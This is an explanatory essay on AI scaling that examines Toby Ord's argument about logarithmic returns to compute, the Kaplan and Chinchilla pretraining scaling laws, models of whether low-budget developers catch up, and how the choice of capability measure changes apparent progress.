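# Exponentially rising inputs and linear capability gains in AI scaling

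## What a logarithmic axis shows and what the dispute is about

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made their systems more capable largely by using more computation to build and run them, a strategy known as scaling. The gains have been steady, but each has taken far more computation than the one before. When researchers plot capability against computation, the points often fall on a straight line only if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, which means that each equal gain in capability requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Critics, above all the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, read this as steep diminishing returns that must slow progress once the inputs stop growing exponentially. Defenders of scaling mostly accept the pattern but dispute what follows from it.

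### Compute and where it goes

AI researchers call computation "compute". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) in its *Estimation* documentation. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Writers abbreviate the huge totals, so 4e21 FLOP means a 4 followed by 21 zeros.

Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and the training software adjusts it after each prediction to make the right answer more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model writes whole answers to hard problems, and the software rewards those that a checker judges correct. Pretraining and RL together make up training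 compute, which a developer spends once to produce the model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, and somebody pays for it again on every task. Ord, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the hours the employee then gets for each piece of work.

### What a straight line means

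On a logarithmic axis, each evenly spaced mark multiplies the previous value by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000, whereas on an ordinary axis each mark adds the same amount, as in 1, 2, 3, 4. This helps with data that range from thousands to billions, because an ordinary axis would squeeze all but the largest values together near zero. The meaning of a straight line also depends on which axis, if either, is logarithmic.

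| Chart | Equation of a straight line | What the line means | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-y (vertical axis logarithmic) | log y = a + b·x | Exponential growth: each equal step in x multiplies y by the same factor | Transistors on a chip, by year |
| Log-x (horizontal axis logarithmic) | y = a + b·log x | Logarithmic returns: each equal gain in y multiplies x by the same factor | Exam accuracy of a model, by compute |
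| Log-log (both axes logarithmic) | log y = a + b·log x, or y = k·x^b | A power law: multiplying x by one factor multiplies y by another | Prediction error of a model, by compute |

A power law can describe good returns or dreadful ones, depending on the exponent b; the exponents for pretraining are very small.

*Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord's essay for the research group Forethought, is built on the contrast between log-y and log-x charts. The usual chart of Moore's law, the exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, has a logarithmic vertical axis that runs from a thousand to 50 billion. Fifty years of growth look like a steady climb on that axis, so the log-y chart understates what happened. A log-x chart overstates progress, because a similar climb represents an output that hardly responds to its input. Statisticians call log-y charts "log-linear" and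 log-x charts "linear-log", names that readers easily confuse, and Ord proposed "log-x chart" as a plainer label.

Ord was reacting to a chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, a model trained by RL to work through a problem in writing before it answers. One panel plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, against training compute, and the other plots it against compute used at test time. Both sets of points climb steadily, and the caption describes performance as improving "smoothly". OpenAI labelled the horizontal axes as logarithmic but, as Ord complained, put no numbers on them, so a reader cannot tell how much more compute a step to the right represents. Other figures in the announcement give some idea. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and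 93% with 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function. The last result is 19 points above the first and used roughly a thousand times the inference compute, but the method of choosing the answer also changed, so the three figures do not lie on one curve.

A log-x chart is still a valid way to show the data, and when compute spans many powers of ten there is hardly another, but its slope can mislead readers. Suppose a model scores 20 points with one unit of compute and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase, so that score = 20 + 10·log₁₀(compute). The last two columns below show where each result falls on two horizontal axes, each a metre long.

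| Compute | Score | Extra compute for the last 10 points | Position on a logarithmic axis | Position on a linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | 0 cm | 0.001 cm |
| 10 | 30 | 9 | 20 cm | 0.01 cm |
| 100 | 40 | 90 | 40 cm | 0.1 cm |
| 1,000 | 50 | 900 | 60 cm | 1 cm |
| 10,000 | 60 | 9,000 | 80 cm | 10 cm |
| 100,000 | 70 | 90,000 | 100 cm | 100 cm |

On the logarithmic axis, the score rises in a straight line. On the linear axis, which is one metre long, it rises from 20 to 50 in the first centimetre, then flattens, and takes the last 90 centimetres to rise from 60 to 70. One more unit of compute adds about 4.3/C points, where C is the compute already in use, so doubling C halves the gain from the next unit.

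A score out of 100 cannot follow a straight line on a log-x chart indefinitely. Over a wide enough range of inputs, the curve is S-shaped, flat at the bottom and near the ceiling. Ord still thinks "logarithmic returns" is a fair summary, because the curve looks nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, where most of the gains happen.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The best-known real series is OpenAI's line of GPT models. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord put the training compute of GPT-2 at 4e21 FLOP, GPT-3 at 3e23 and GPT-4 at 2e25, which is an increase of about 70 times at each step. On a linear axis a metre long with GPT-4 at the far end, GPT-3 would sit 1.5 centimetres from zero and GPT-2 a fifth of a millimetre. Ord agrees that each model was a perceptible leap over its predecessor, but adds that one would hope so. On the podcast he compared this to expecting a £70 bottle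 of wine to taste noticeably better than a £1 bottle.

These figures are estimates. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, and marks the number as low-precision. For some other models, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions), with an average error of a factor of 2.2. On a logarithmic axis, that error is about a third of a tenfold step, while successive GPT models are nearly two tenfold steps apart, so it would barely change the overall pattern. The estimate for GPT-2 is less certain. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumed 15 billion tokens of training text, but a commenter pointed to Epoch's guess of 3 billion tokens repeated a hundred times, which is twenty times as many in total. If the 15 billion figure were right, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would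 have been much larger than 70-fold.

Another 70-fold increase from GPT-4 would bring training compute to about 1.5e27 FLOP. The largest estimate in Epoch's mid-2025 list was 4.6e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, or 22 times GPT-4. Costs also multiply with each generation. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, a blog post from before GPT-5 came out, gave training costs of $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. It then took a GPT-5 figure that it called extremely unreliable and multiplied by 30 for each later generation, reaching $2 trillion for GPT-7. The post's labels stand for full generations of progress, whatever OpenAI names its models.

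### Why a forecast of progress is a forecast of inputs

Steady progress over time and logarithmic returns to compute are compatible, and a little algebra shows how. Let K be capability, C compute and t time in years. Logarithmic returns mean

K = a + b·log C.

If compute grows exponentially, multiplying by g every year from a starting level C₀, then log C = log C₀ + t·log g. Putting this into the first equation gives

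K = (a + b·log C₀) + (b·log g)·t.

Capability therefore rises in a straight line over time with slope b·log g, where b measures how strongly the technology responds to compute and g is the factor by which developers increase compute each year. In the toy table, b is 10 points per tenfold rise. Ord cites an estimate from Epoch that training compute has grown fourfold a year, which would yield 6 points a year. With the same b, doubling compute each year would yield 3 points a year, and keeping it level would yield none. If developers instead added one unit of compute a year, going from one unit to two would add 3 points, but going from nine to ten would add less than half a point. Anyone who extends a capability trend thus also assumes that inputs will keep multiplying at the same rate.

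Physical compute, C, is only part of the input, because better algorithms reach the same performance with less of it. Researchers combine the two as effective compute, A·C, where A measures how much algorithmic efficiency has improved since some starting date. Capability becomes K = a + b·log(A·C), and the growth rates of A and C add together in the slope of K over time. Ord uses Epoch's estimate that algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the toy model gains 10.8 points a year, of which algorithms contribute a little over 40%. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow to 4.8 points a year.

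That last "if" may not hold, because the search for better algorithms consists largely of experiments, which also use compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built this into a formal model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the time skilled humans take on tasks that an AI agent completes successfully 50% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The derivation follows.

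1. The time horizon Y is some function of effective training compute: Y = F(A·C).
2. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute E: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ. Here λ expresses how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
3. After a short transition, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and total research compute both grew at constant rates. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of that compute, F has to be a power law.
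5. The growth rate of the time horizon is then a constant multiple of the growth rate of compute.

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. This is the identity above with the logarithm of the time horizon as K, except that slower growth in compute now also slows algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and his co-authors checked one implication on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models that differ internally in compute but hardly in algorithms. They plotted time horizon against training compute on a log-log chart and gave each pairing of model family and benchmark its own constant. A single shared slope then accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had divided its compute between size and data. They do not consider this decisive, because they tested only two families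 and the points levelled off somewhat at the top. As an illustration, they also applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model then puts a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend.

The algebra is correct, but the model behind that forecast rests on two assumptions that could fail. One is that compute is the bottleneck for algorithmic research, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more hardware. The other is that b stays fixed, and there is some evidence against this. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, reports that time horizons doubled every three and a half months in 2024–2025, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend, while compute costs grew no faster than before. If that reading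 is right, a new training method, probably RL, steepened the slope, and a forecast based only on input growth would have missed the change. In its own paper, METR predicts that limits on compute will slow the trend somewhat and that more investment in algorithms will partly offset the slowdown.

### The critics' argument and four replies

The critics' case can now be put in order:

1. On common measures, each equal gain in capability multiplies the compute it takes by a roughly constant factor.
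2. Capability has therefore risen steadily over time largely because compute has grown exponentially.
3. Compute cannot grow exponentially for ever, since it takes money, chips, electricity and data.
4. Better algorithms lower the cost of every gain by a constant factor, but the next gain still costs the same multiple of the last.
5. So the gains from present kinds of scaling will slow when the growth of inputs slows.

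Premise 4 matters less to the argument than it seems to. Ord compares algorithmic progress to lowering the constant in front of an exponential-time algorithm, which computer scientists do not count as a great advance. This correctly describes the curve on any one day, but a threefold cut every year compounds, and in the identity it adds exactly as much to the slope as a threefold yearly rise in compute. The premise implies a slowdown only if efficiency gains also stop, or if they depend on compute as they do in Whitfill's model.

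Defenders make four replies:

- Inputs do keep growing: Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the supply of data alone would permit training runs of at least 6e28 FLOP by 2030, nearly 3,000 times GPT-4.
- Efficiency improves, so a level of performance that only an extravagant budget can reach today comes within ordinary reach a few years later.
- The laws predict, and a developer about to commit a large sum needs to know what capability it will buy, a point that the French AI safety centre CeSIA makes in its teaching material.
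- Value is convex, meaning that each further equal step of capability is worth more than the last, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman holds.

The two camps agree on a good deal. Ord fully accepts the third reply and calls the scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate performance to compute, evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He also allows that the fourth may be true: if revenue rises fast enough with capability, each generation of models can pay for the next until power, chips or data run short. He worries about the case where ten times the training compute brings in only five times the revenue, because investors would eventually notice. Ryan Greenblatt disagrees more sharply in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He argues that a rising cost per task may just reflect larger tasks, which would also have cost more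 in human labour.

Ord summarized his position on 3 February 2026 in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a forum exchange with readers. It is more moderate than the brute-force criticism people often take from his essays. He wrote that the gains are real but time-limited, because they come from exponentially increasing inputs, which cannot continue forever. He also thinks the growth in inputs may be hiding basic flaws in the learning algorithms. In his view, adding more chips is already becoming less effective as a way to get useful capabilities from pretraining, and soon will for RL and inference. He is neutral on whether the formal scaling laws will keep holding. He allows that new paradigms may replace old ones, which would make the long upward trend a stack of S-curves, as he thinks Moore's law may be. But nobody can count on new paradigms arriving in time,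 so he expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half.

Ben West, a participant in the thread, asked whether capabilities that kept rising in a straight line to the end of 2026 would show that a new S-curve had begun. Ord did not commit to that test. He saw room for roughly another tenfold increase in RL compute before it matched pretraining, and a further tenfold beyond that, so he expected at most a modest slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. A straight line through 2026 would therefore not contradict his forecast. Given the identity, a line that stayed straight after compute growth had slowed would be stronger evidence of a new S-curve.

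## What pretraining scaling laws say about returns to compute

The longest and smoothest evidence on returns to compute comes from pretraining, where researchers measure loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions. Whether loss is a good stand-in for capability is a separate question. The loss on each token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 6 nats typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.25%, compared with about 5% at 3 nats.

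### The 2020 law and its 20th power

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, at many sizes. The smallest had 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the largest 1.5 billion, and the training text ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other inputs were plentiful. For compute C, divided as well as possible between a larger model and more text, the fit was

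L = (k/C)^0.050,

where k is a constant. Kaplan and his co-authors noted that power laws bring diminishing returns. Ord showed how severe these are by turning the formula round in his Forethought essay:

1. Define accuracy a as 1/L, so that higher is better. (This is not the share of tokens the model gets right.)
2. The law becomes a ∝ C^0.050, so accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute.
3. Solving for compute gives C ∝ a^20.
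4. Doubling accuracy, which is the same as halving the loss, therefore takes 2^20 or about a million times the compute.

The same steps work for the other two inputs. The powers in the table are 1 divided by the exponent, rounded as Ord rounds them, and the multiples use the unrounded powers.

| Input | Exponent of the loss | Input grows as this power of accuracy | Multiple needed to halve the loss |
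|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.050 | 20th | about 1,000,000 |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 13th | about 9,000 |
| Data | 0.095 | 11th | about 1,500 |

In Ord's example from the original chart, halving the loss from 6 nats to 3 took an increase in compute from about 9e12 to 9e18 FLOP. Both amounts are tiny by today's standards. Under the same scaling law, halving the loss again to 1.5 nats would take about 9e24 FLOP, a little under half of GPT-4's training compute, and halving it once more to 0.75 nats would take about 9e30.

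Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the trend to continue that far. Natural language has some entropy, meaning that even the best predictor cannot fully predict the next word, so the loss has to level off above zero. They also found that their fits contradicted each other. Their recipe for efficient training increased the data only slowly, roughly as C^0.27. Loss limited by data would then fall as about C^-0.03, but under the compute law it would fall as C^-0.05, so the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data could support. They put the crossing at about 1.7 nats and 9e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten in the numbers. GPT-4 is estimated to have used more than 20 times that much compute, so by their estimate the 2020 law had probably stopped holding before GPT-4.

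They suggested thinking about the levelling off by imagining a string of random tokens appended to every text. The tokens would raise every model's loss by a constant that training could not remove, so the distance from this noise floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself. They wrote that even a small cut in that distance might bring a significant gain in quality.

### The Chinchilla law

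Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put such a floor into the formula. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of text. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training on limited data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

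The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test it. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For those numbers, the formula gives a size penalty of about 0.05 nats and a data penalty of 0.22, so Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla used the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, for penalties of 0.09 and 0.14. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. Under the 2020 recipe, a tenfold rise in compute would have gone to 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both by the same factor, about 3.2.

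The return to compute follows from the formula in four steps:

1. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens.
2. The best split is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. The two penalties therefore stay in fixed proportion as compute grows, which requires N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).
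4. Putting these back into the formula gives L − E = K·C^-γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β).

With the unrounded published values (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), γ is 0.155 and K about 1,070.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, however, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla. The fitting software had stopped too early because the DeepMind team averaged errors that it should have summed, as one of the lead authors confirmed. Rounding β to 0.28 made the fit worse. The refit gives E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which raises γ to 0.178.

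*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and still reached the same practical guidance on how to divide compute. But the fitting procedure remains somewhat arbitrary. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the grid of starting values for the search, which many researchers still use, as "entirely heuristic".

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the jump in the exponent from 0.05 to 0.155 or 0.178 mainly to differences in measurement, not to a threefold improvement in training methods. The 2020 team studied small models, fitted a curve with no floor on the loss, and left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers. In a model with around ten million other parameters, that table is about half of the total. When Pearce and Song applied the 2020 counting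 method and model sizes to the Chinchilla formula, they roughly recovered the 2020 exponents.

### One 70-fold step on both laws

The two laws put very different values on the 70-fold step between successive GPT models.

| Law | What falls | Exponent | Fall from 70 times the compute | Compute multiple that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law | Total loss | 0.050 | 19% | about 1,000,000 |
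| Chinchilla, published fit | Reducible loss, L − E | 0.155 | 48% | about 88 |
| Chinchilla, refit | Reducible loss, L − E | 0.178 | 53% | about 49 |

Ord argues the opposite in a Forethought essay, reading the Chinchilla paper's results as, if anything, worse news for returns to compute. The paper's curve of loss against compute is not quite straight on a log-log chart. It flattens as compute grows, so resources must grow faster than any power of accuracy. The published fit can be used to check this by comparing total and reducible loss for well-trained models at the GPT compute budgets and one step beyond them.

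| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e21 (GPT-2) | 0.48 | 2.18 | – |
| 3e23 (GPT-3) | 0.25 | 1.95 | 11% |
| 2e25 (GPT-4) | 0.13 | 1.83 | 6% |
| 1.4e27 | 0.07 | 1.77 | 3% |

Ord is right about total loss, and could have made the point more strongly. The 2020 law predicts that loss falls by 19% at every step, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts falls of 11%, then 6%, then 3%. Around GPT-4's budget, the compute required grows as roughly the 90th power of Ord's accuracy. No budget could halve the GPT-2 loss of 2.18, because 1.09 is below the minimum loss in the Chinchilla law.

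But even a perfect predictor could not get below the same floor. If E is the entropy of text, the bend in the curve mostly reflects how unpredictable text is, and it is poor evidence about how well the models learn. When accuracy is measured from the floor, compute grows as the 6.5th power of accuracy on the published fit and the 5.6th on the refit, which is still steep but far below the 20th. Some of the bend might have another cause, as Hoffmann and colleagues reported curvature that they left for future work. I give that possibility little weight within the range they tested, because the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, whose only source of curvature is the floor, left errors tightly clustered around zero once they dropped five runs with very little data.

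The three steps in the table cut the loss by about 0.23, 0.12 and 0.06 nats. Each step nearly halves the remaining error, so it gains about half as much as the step before.

### What subtracting the floor assumes

Mathematically, the loss must have some floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that expected loss exactly equals the entropy of the next token given its context, plus a non-negative term for how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. More parameters and data can shrink only the second term.

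The fitted E may not equal the entropy of text. It is extrapolated from models whose losses are all above it, and it includes any loss that would remain however large N and D became. If transformers had a flaw that scale could not fix, the fit would count the resulting loss as part of the entropy. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) equates the two only under assumptions about infinite data and compute, which nobody can test directly. The entropy also depends on the collection of text and how much context the model reads. More context never makes the next token less predictable, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, so a model that reads longer passages may have a lower minimum loss.

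These corrections are sizable at today's budgets. The published Chinchilla fit puts the irreducible loss E at 1.69, and the refit puts it at 1.82. By about 2.7e25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used, the published law predicts losses below 1.82, which the refit rules out at any budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, accordingly calls the scaling law a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

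For recent models, the size of the reducible loss depends heavily on the estimated floor, E. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reaches 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reaches 0.682. DeepSeek's total loss is 7% higher than Kimi's, but its reducible loss is twice as high. If Kimi's own loss is used as the floor, an alternative the paper also tests, Kimi has no reducible loss. The claim that compute nearly halves the reducible loss is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of E, which matters more as models get closer to the floor.

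### Is scaling a form of brute force?

In his Forethought essay, Ord supports the arithmetic with an analogy from computer science. Computer scientists classify algorithms by how the amount of computation they need grows with the size n of the problem. If it grows polynomially, such as n³, doubling n multiplies the computation by a fixed factor, here 8. If it grows exponentially, each unit added to n multiplies the computation. Trying every combination of a lock with n digits takes up to 10^n attempts, so one more digit makes the search ten times as long. As a rough rule, computer scientists consider polynomial problems tractable and exponential ones intractable.

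Ord calls the exponential growth in compute behind o1's log-x chart characteristic of brute force. The 2020 law is better because compute grows polynomially with accuracy, but it grows as the 20th power. Computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3, and Ord thinks a problem that scaled this steeply would rarely count as tractable.

I think the analogy is weaker than the arithmetic. In the computer scientist's version, n is the size of a problem that the algorithm must solve correctly. A scaling law keeps the task fixed and relates compute to precision, so whether the growth is polynomial or exponential depends on how precision is measured. For example, an opinion poll's sampling error falls with the square root of the number of people interviewed. Halving the error takes four times as many interviews, so the number of interviews grows as the square of 1/error, which is polynomial. Each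 further decimal place takes a hundred times as many, so the number also grows exponentially with the number of decimal places, but people don't conclude from this that polling is brute force. Similarly, under the Chinchilla law, compute grows polynomially, as the 6.5th power of 1/(L − E), and exponentially with the number of times L − E is halved, by a factor of 88 each time.

Pretraining also does not work by trying every possibility, as one might to find a lock's combination. With the 50,257-token vocabulary used in the 2020 experiments, there are about 10^94 possible passages of 20 tokens, and GPT-4's training took about 10^25 operations, far too few to try them all. A model that predicts unseen passages well must have found patterns that carry over from one text to another. This is consistent with Ord's claim, which is only that brute force often produces the same relationship. Other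 methods, such as polling, also produce it.

The classification also describes what happens as n grows without limit, while a developer only needs to get far enough. Ord himself makes this point when he explains why the laws impressed people such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. He says there was a lot of room to scale up, and a large company could afford to spend even thousands of times more than any previous experiment had cost.

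Compute requirements still rise steeply, and theory gives some idea of how much of that steepness is avoidable. Hoffmann and colleagues note that results on simple two-layer networks suggest an exponent of 1/2 for model size, and that 1/2 is also the best possible rate for data with this kind of training. With both at 1/2, γ would be 0.25, and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 49 or 88. Ord points to the human mind, which needs far less text, as evidence that better-scaling methods exist. Until someone finds one, the practical conclusion is the one Lu (2026) draws in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*: required compute rises so fast as loss nears its floor that steady progress needs hardware, algorithms and systems to keep becoming more efficient.

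### Do small budgets catch up?

If the leaders face steep diminishing returns, developers with little money might eventually catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model this possibility in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They use the Chinchilla law, L = 1.7 + 1070·C^-0.155, to compare a leader with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on training every year. Both start with the same budget and train on the same kind of text. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year, while the meek developer's grows about fourfold.

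On these numbers, the leader's advantage peaks at about 0.2 nats after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 nats after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. With the 2020 exponent, the advantage peaks only after about ten years, but the gap still closes eventually. Gundlach and his co-authors also tried a leader whose budget growth stalls after five years, which made little difference.

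The result depends on measuring the gap as a difference. Measured as a ratio, the gap widens, and after ten years the meek developer's reducible loss is about seven times the leader's. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), three of whose five authors also worked on the earlier paper, proves that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as an exam score. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes, under mild conditions, only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C). A capability that rises in a straight line on a chart with compute on a log scale grows faster than that, and the leader's advantage on it increases by the same amount every year.

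The evidence for convergence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had narrowed markedly. But this comparison measures what is cheap to use, and a rich developer may have trained the cheap model at great expense. Their account of inference explains why models compared by price should converge faster than models compared by training budget. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford a model ten times as large, which corresponds to about 100 times the training compute. To compare training budgets, they had to use parameter counts as a rough proxy. The gap between small models and the best looked constant or growing, but they called the result inconclusive. They also limit their claim to models that imitate a fixed body of human text.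 It may not hold for models trained with RL or synthetic data, or where AI systems compete directly.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, seem to offer a more direct test. Fogelson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these models have matched expensive proprietary ones after a delay of "often less than a year", citing measurements from 2024 and 2025. They describe the evidence on whether the gap is shrinking as sparse and mixed.

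The model implies that a fixed-budget developer's lag behind the leader, measured in years, keeps growing, so even a firm measurement of a short, steady lag would not confirm the model. If this "meek" developer's effective compute grows fourfold a year while the leader's grows 14-fold, the meek developer takes ten years to reach what the leader reached in about five. A developer that stays less than a year behind must be increasing its effective compute about as fast as the leader, whether by spending more or by learning from the leader's models. Open-weight developers who keep pace are therefore not meek in the model's sense, and their record is little evidence of what happens to developers whose budgets stay fixed.

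## How the choice of capability measure changes the curve

Claims about diminishing returns depend on how capability is measured, just as a leader's advantage can shrink on one measure and hold steady on another. The claim that each equal gain in capability multiplies the compute required needs a scale that defines equal gains, and the common scales disagree. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, rose from 125.8 to 150. The 50% time horizon in METR's January 2026 table rose about 61-fold between the same models, from 3.5 to 214 minutes. Progress therefore looks steady on a chart of the ECI but explosive on a chart of time horizons in minutes.

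### What survives a change of scale

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came first but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability are in practice only ordinal, and that people keep reading them as interval or ratio scales.

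Any increasing rescaling of an ordinal measure is as good as the original. In the toy model used earlier, score = 20 + 10·log₁₀(compute). From this score we can define a second, R = 10^((score − 20)/10), and a third, 2^R.

| Compute | Original score | R | 2^R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 23 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 26 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 29 | 8 | 256 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Shape against compute | logarithmic | straight line | exponential |

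All three columns rank the five models in the same order. If the exam results show only that order, they are no more evidence of diminishing returns than of constant or rising ones.

Rescaling the capability measure does not change statements about inputs or about when milestones are reached. GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-3 on any scale of capability. If a new algorithm reaches an old model's score with a third of the compute, it also does so on every rescaling of that score. If capability depends only on effective compute, halving the growth rate of effective compute doubles the wait for every later milestone. Ord's warning about finite inputs therefore does not depend on the log-x chart, although his phrase "poor returns" requires some scale of capability.

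### Loss and exam scores

Loss has a true zero and a real unit, the nat, so it is a ratio scale of prediction error, but that does not make it a ratio scale of capability. Even between two measures of prediction error, equal proportional improvements on one can be unequal on the other. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Halving the loss from 6 nats to 3 cuts perplexity 20-fold, from 403 to 20, whereas halving it again to 1.5 nats cuts perplexity only 4.5-fold. Lewis compares loss with human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

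The S-shape of benchmark percentages comes from the limits of the test, since a score of zero seldom means complete incapability and a full score does not mean mastery. A common description of the shape is the logistic curve. If p is the share of correct answers and C is compute, then

p = 1/(1 + (C₀/C)^b),

where C₀ is the compute that yields 50%. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = (C/C₀)^b. The odds of a correct answer thus follow a power law in compute, with no ceiling, while the percentage follows an S-curve. Going from 50% to 73% to 88% multiplies the odds by about 2.7 each time, although the gain in points shrinks from 23 to 15.

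Which capability measure matters depends on the use. In one of Lewis's examples, an autopilot may be useless until it gets almost every control input right, so its value comes from the last fraction of a percent of accuracy. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs might be transformative at any success rate above zero.

### How the ECI puts models and tests on one scale

No single benchmark can cover GPT-4 and the best models of 2026, because the old ones are too easy and the new ones too hard. Epoch gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Lewis gives the equation as

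score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The link function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If α_b = 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. Software then searches for the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best reproduce all the scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

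The zero point and unit size of Epoch's index are conventions. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale. So GPT-5 is not "19% more capable" than GPT-4, even though its score of 150 is 19% higher than GPT-4's 125.8.

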